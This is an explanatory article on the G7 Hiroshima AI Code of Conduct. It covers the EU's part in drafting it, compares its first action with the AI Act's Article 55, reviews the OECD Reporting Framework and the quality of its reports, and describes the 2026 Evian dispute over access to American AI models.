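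## How does the G7 code of conduct for AI developers work, and what was the EU's part in it?

The G7's voluntary Code of Conduct lists eleven things that organisations developing advanced AI should do, such as testing their systems for dangerous capabilities and publishing the results. G7 leaders adopted it on 30 October 2023.

The Commission first announced a code with the United States, at the TTC's meeting in Luleå on 31 May 2023. Vestager promised a draft for generative AI "within the next weeks" and a final version for companies to sign "very, very soon", according to Reuters' *EU's Vestager sees draft code of conduct on AI within weeks* (2023). Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said such codes would be open to all like-minded countries (Newsday's *US, Europe working on voluntary AI code of conduct*). The final code took five months and came from the G7.

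G7 leaders had already set up the Hiroshima Process by the time Vestager spoke. They launched it on 19 May, at their summit in Japan, in response to ChatGPT and the new risks of generative AI. By 13 October their ministers had agreed draft principles, and the Commission opened a public survey on them that day (European Commission's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*). The leaders adopted the final texts 17 days later, so there was probably little time for survey responses to change them.

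### Who contributed what?

The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) describes the principles as the joint work of the EU and the other G7 members, and dates the Commission's work on the Code from the Luleå announcement. Commission President von der Leyen said the texts reflected EU values.

All of this may be true, but the other contributors have claims that are at least as strong:

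- Japan held the G7 presidency, started the process and ran it.
- The United States announced the idea of a code together with the Commission, and already had one of its own. Inflection, an American AI developer, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the Code builds on commitments made at the White House in July 2023 and extends them beyond the US.
- The OECD wrote the background analysis of generative AI's risks and opportunities, and the Code builds on its AI Principles.

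Without dated drafts like those for the definition of an AI system, it is hard to tell which wording came from the Commission. The first two actions use the phrase "placement on the market", which is standard in EU product law, including the AI Act, and would be odd in a text written only by Americans and Japanese. The Commission was probably a real co-author, but Japan did more to get the Code finished.

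### The principles and the eleven actions

The leaders adopted eleven guiding principles alongside the Code, which sets out a more detailed action for each principle. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers put both texts into a wider policy framework and added a twelfth principle, on using advanced AI responsibly. This principle applies to everyone who works with AI and has no matching action in the Code, which is for developers.

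CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from a Washington think tank, sorts the actions into three groups. With the numbering from the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, they are:

- Managing risk: find and reduce risks before and after release (1), deal with vulnerabilities and misuse after release (2), adopt and disclose risk management policies (5), invest in security (6), help users identify AI-generated content (7), and protect personal data and intellectual property (11).
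- Informing others: publish systems' capabilities and limits (3), and share information about incidents (4).
- Serving society: prioritise research on safety and societal risks (8), build AI for problems such as climate change and health (9), and help to develop technical standards (10).

Standards fit awkwardly in the last group, since most of them would help with managing risk.

Under the Code, organisations should apply the actions in proportion to the risks, and each jurisdiction may implement them in its own way. This flexibility makes conflict with any jurisdiction's rules unlikely, which partly explains why *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) found the Code highly compatible with the AI rules of all the G7 members.

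CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper with Japanese government funding, described the eleven principles as too vague for developers to implement. This criticism is fair for action 9, which a company could satisfy with almost any health project, but less so for action 1, which names specific dangers.

### One action, from the Code to the AI Act

Under action 1, developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should use their own tests and independent outside ones, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harmful things. They should test in secure environments at several points, especially before release, and keep technical documentation up to date. The risks listed in the Code include help with building chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, models that copy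 themselves, harmful bias, and disinformation.

The same action is the basis for the first section of the Reporting Framework, the questionnaire in which organisations describe how they apply the Code. The original questions, in a blank copy from the OECD (2025), cover how organisations classify risks, how they test whether a system is ready to leave development, and whether they use incident reports. The Code calls for independent testing, but the questionnaire asks whether and how an organisation uses outside expertise, and an organisation that answers "no" can still complete its report.

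Article 55 of the AI Act makes a version of action 1 compulsory for providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and hacking.

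| | Code, action 1 | Reporting Framework, section 1 | AI Act, Article 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is bound | Nobody; developers may endorse it | Organisations that choose to report | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they must show | Nothing, though they should document their tests | A written description of their practices | Documented evaluations and adversarial tests, and reports of serious incidents |
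| Who checks | Nobody | The OECD, for completeness only | The AI Office |
| What happens on failure | Nothing | Possible removal from the OECD's list of participants | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible restriction or withdrawal of the model |

The duties get stricter from left to right, but Article 55 leaves out the many developers whose models fall below the systemic-risk category. It also leaves out much of what the Code says about ordinary harms such as bias and privacy, though other parts of EU law deal with some of these. A company with a mid-sized model could therefore follow action 1 closely and have no duties under Article 55.

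At the IGF session, Heikkilä named the risk-based approach as one of the few constants across the many AI governance initiatives, present in both the AI Act and the Code. Both texts do use it, but differently. Legislators decided which uses and models carry more duties under the AI Act, while under the Code each developer judges its own risks and how much effort they deserve.

The Code may also have influenced the Act. Members of the European Parliament who worked on the law told CSIS that the Code had directly inspired some sections. This is possible because the Code came out about six weeks before the political agreement on the Act. The paper's example is the provision on codes of practice, which, like the AI Office's founding decision, refers to international approaches.

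These members also hoped the G7 would develop its Code until companies that followed it had a presumption of conformity with the EU's requirements for general-purpose models. This would have given companies a strong reason to sign up. Instead, the EU drew up its own Code of Practice, and the OECD now warns participants that reporting under the G7 Code does not count as compliance with any other framework.

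### The Reporting Framework

When the leaders adopted the Code, the Commission said the first signatories would follow "in the near future". The G7 had also promised tools to monitor how organisations apply the Code. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design them (G7, *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, 2024). After a pilot that summer, the OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025, more than 15 months after the Code's adoption.

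Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names thirteen developers that committed to report, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All thirteen are American or Japanese, although the Commission had helped write the Code and urged developers to sign it as soon as possible.

Iida, the Japanese chair of the IGF session, said that the OECD published 20 reports on 22 April 2025. The OECD's list has 19 reports dated 23 April or earlier and a twentieth dated 28 May, so he was probably rounding or counting one that was still in preparation. The OECD published five more before the end of the year.

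The OECD launched version 2.0 of the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD (2026), this version has a simpler structure, covers newer technology such as AI agents, and separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their work) so that each group can focus on the questions relevant to it. The OECD especially wanted more small and medium-sized firms to take part. It estimated that the pilot questionnaire would take three to four hours to complete (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*).

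By late November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, and 35 of those reports were published in 2026. Sixteen of the 25 organisations from the first year had reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Organisations in the EU submitted four reports in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. Ten of those thirteen came from French organisations, which suggests that France's G7 presidency did more to recruit them than the Commission did.

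Participation has grown, but less than the launch of version 2.0 suggested. More than 50 organisations had pledged to report under it, but only about 20 of them had a new report on the list six months later. Amazon and France's Mistral AI, Europe's best-known model developer, were missing. Many of the newcomers are small firms that use or adapt AI, so the number of participants is a poor guide to how many advanced developers apply the Code.

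### Are the reports any good?

Iida also said at the IGF session that the reports contained useful lessons but were a "little bit difficult to read and understand". Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, after reviewing the first 24 reports, surveying 110 people in the AI field and interviewing some of the framework's designers and users.

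They found that most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not distinguish between what they did and what they planned. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one covered specific models and ten mixed the two, which makes them difficult to compare. A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change or delete.

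The most worrying finding is that the developers that matter most, which face intense public scrutiny and have the staff to answer in detail, sometimes gave less detail than smaller companies and pointed to their own published policies. This is partly because many questions in the questionnaire were about whether an organisation does something rather than what exactly it does.

The study comes from two American research organisations, Brookings and the Center for Democracy & Technology. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. These ties are less of a concern because the study did not praise the reports.

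The OECD's own analysis, from September 2025, was more positive. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, according to EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*. But the analysis relied on the organisations' descriptions of themselves, so it is better evidence of what they want readers to know than of what they do. It is too early to tell whether version 2.0 has produced better reports. The OECD plans another review, based on reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

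### The case for reports that nobody verifies

The OECD checks that an organisation submitting a report comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it does not check the substance of the answers (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). It may delist an organisation that gives inaccurate information, acts contrary to its report or goes more than a year without submitting a new one. Because the OECD does not verify the answers, it depends on others to find inaccurate information or conduct that contradicts a report.

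Supporters argue that reporting is useful anyway. The OECD (2026) says that comparable information builds trust and spreads good practice. Bogen and colleagues found that filling in the questionnaire can reveal gaps inside a company and force departments to agree on who is responsible for what. Business customers can also use the reports to choose suppliers and write contracts. CSIS points out that a voluntary text can acquire some legal weight if courts use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

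The internal benefits are the most convincing part of this case, because they don't depend on outsiders believing the report. The argument from trust is weaker, because a careful company gains little if readers can't distinguish its report from a careless competitor's well-written one. Ranking or scoring the reports might help, but participants objected to that proposal in interviews by University of Tokyo researchers, summarised by Bogen and colleagues.

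Mandatory audits would solve the verification problem, but the G7 has no power to impose them and they would probably drive away many of the volunteers. Participation is already fragile, since fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the framework had submitted a report. Bogen and colleagues recommend a more modest option, in which each report states which parts an independent auditor has checked, when and with what result. This would place very little burden on companies without audits and would let readers tell audited reports from unaudited ones.

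### The ministers' declaration of May 2026

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the launch of version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework. In their declaration, they praised the framework as a key platform for making different approaches to AI risk more coherent. They also planned talks with the OECD and the international network of AI safety institutes (now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) on how to compare risk assessments.

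The declaration does not mention the Code of Conduct by name. In 2023 the leaders wanted "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, whereas the ministers wanted it to be "secure, responsible and trustworthy" and put more emphasis on adoption by small businesses. The change may reflect the Trump administration's preferences, but the text does not show who asked for it.

### Evian and the dispute over access to American models

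Two weeks later, a dispute that the Code was not designed to handle overshadowed the AI talks at the G7 leaders' summit in Evian, France. On 12 June 2026, three days before the summit began, the US government issued an order that led the American developer Anthropic to withdraw two of its most advanced models.

European users lost access to the two models, but accounts of the order differ. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, writes that Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend them on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina (2026), in *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian*, describe a decision to block foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models. Both could be right if the order covered only foreigners and Anthropic turned the models off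 for everyone because it could not quickly check users' nationality. This is a guess that only the order itself could settle.

The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined the leaders for a working lunch on 17 June. According to Bitter, the leaders agreed on sharing data, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. They also wanted the G7's cyber experts to exchange more information about the most advanced models. The agreement on common standards is close to what the EU and the US had planned in the Joint Roadmap of 2022.

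The leaders made less visible progress on access. French President Emmanuel Macron, the host, said he expected progress within weeks on opening leading American models to more countries. Reports after the summit described a US-led coalition with a "trusted partner" programme, but it is unclear whether it ever started. Neither account includes the date when access returned or a specific request from the Commission. The Commission's closest thing to a public position was von der Leyen's general call for partnership that month.

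The Code did not help the EU in this dispute. All eleven actions are for organisations that develop AI, and none requires a government to keep a model available to its allies. The AI Act has the same limit, as it sets conditions for selling a model in the EU but cannot make a foreign company sell one there.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. Italy, Canada and France each used their presidencies to advance the Reporting Framework, but the ministers' declaration does not commit the United States to doing the same. The OECD could keep collecting reports without much attention from the G7. But American companies build most of the leading models, and may have less reason to report if their own government loses interest.
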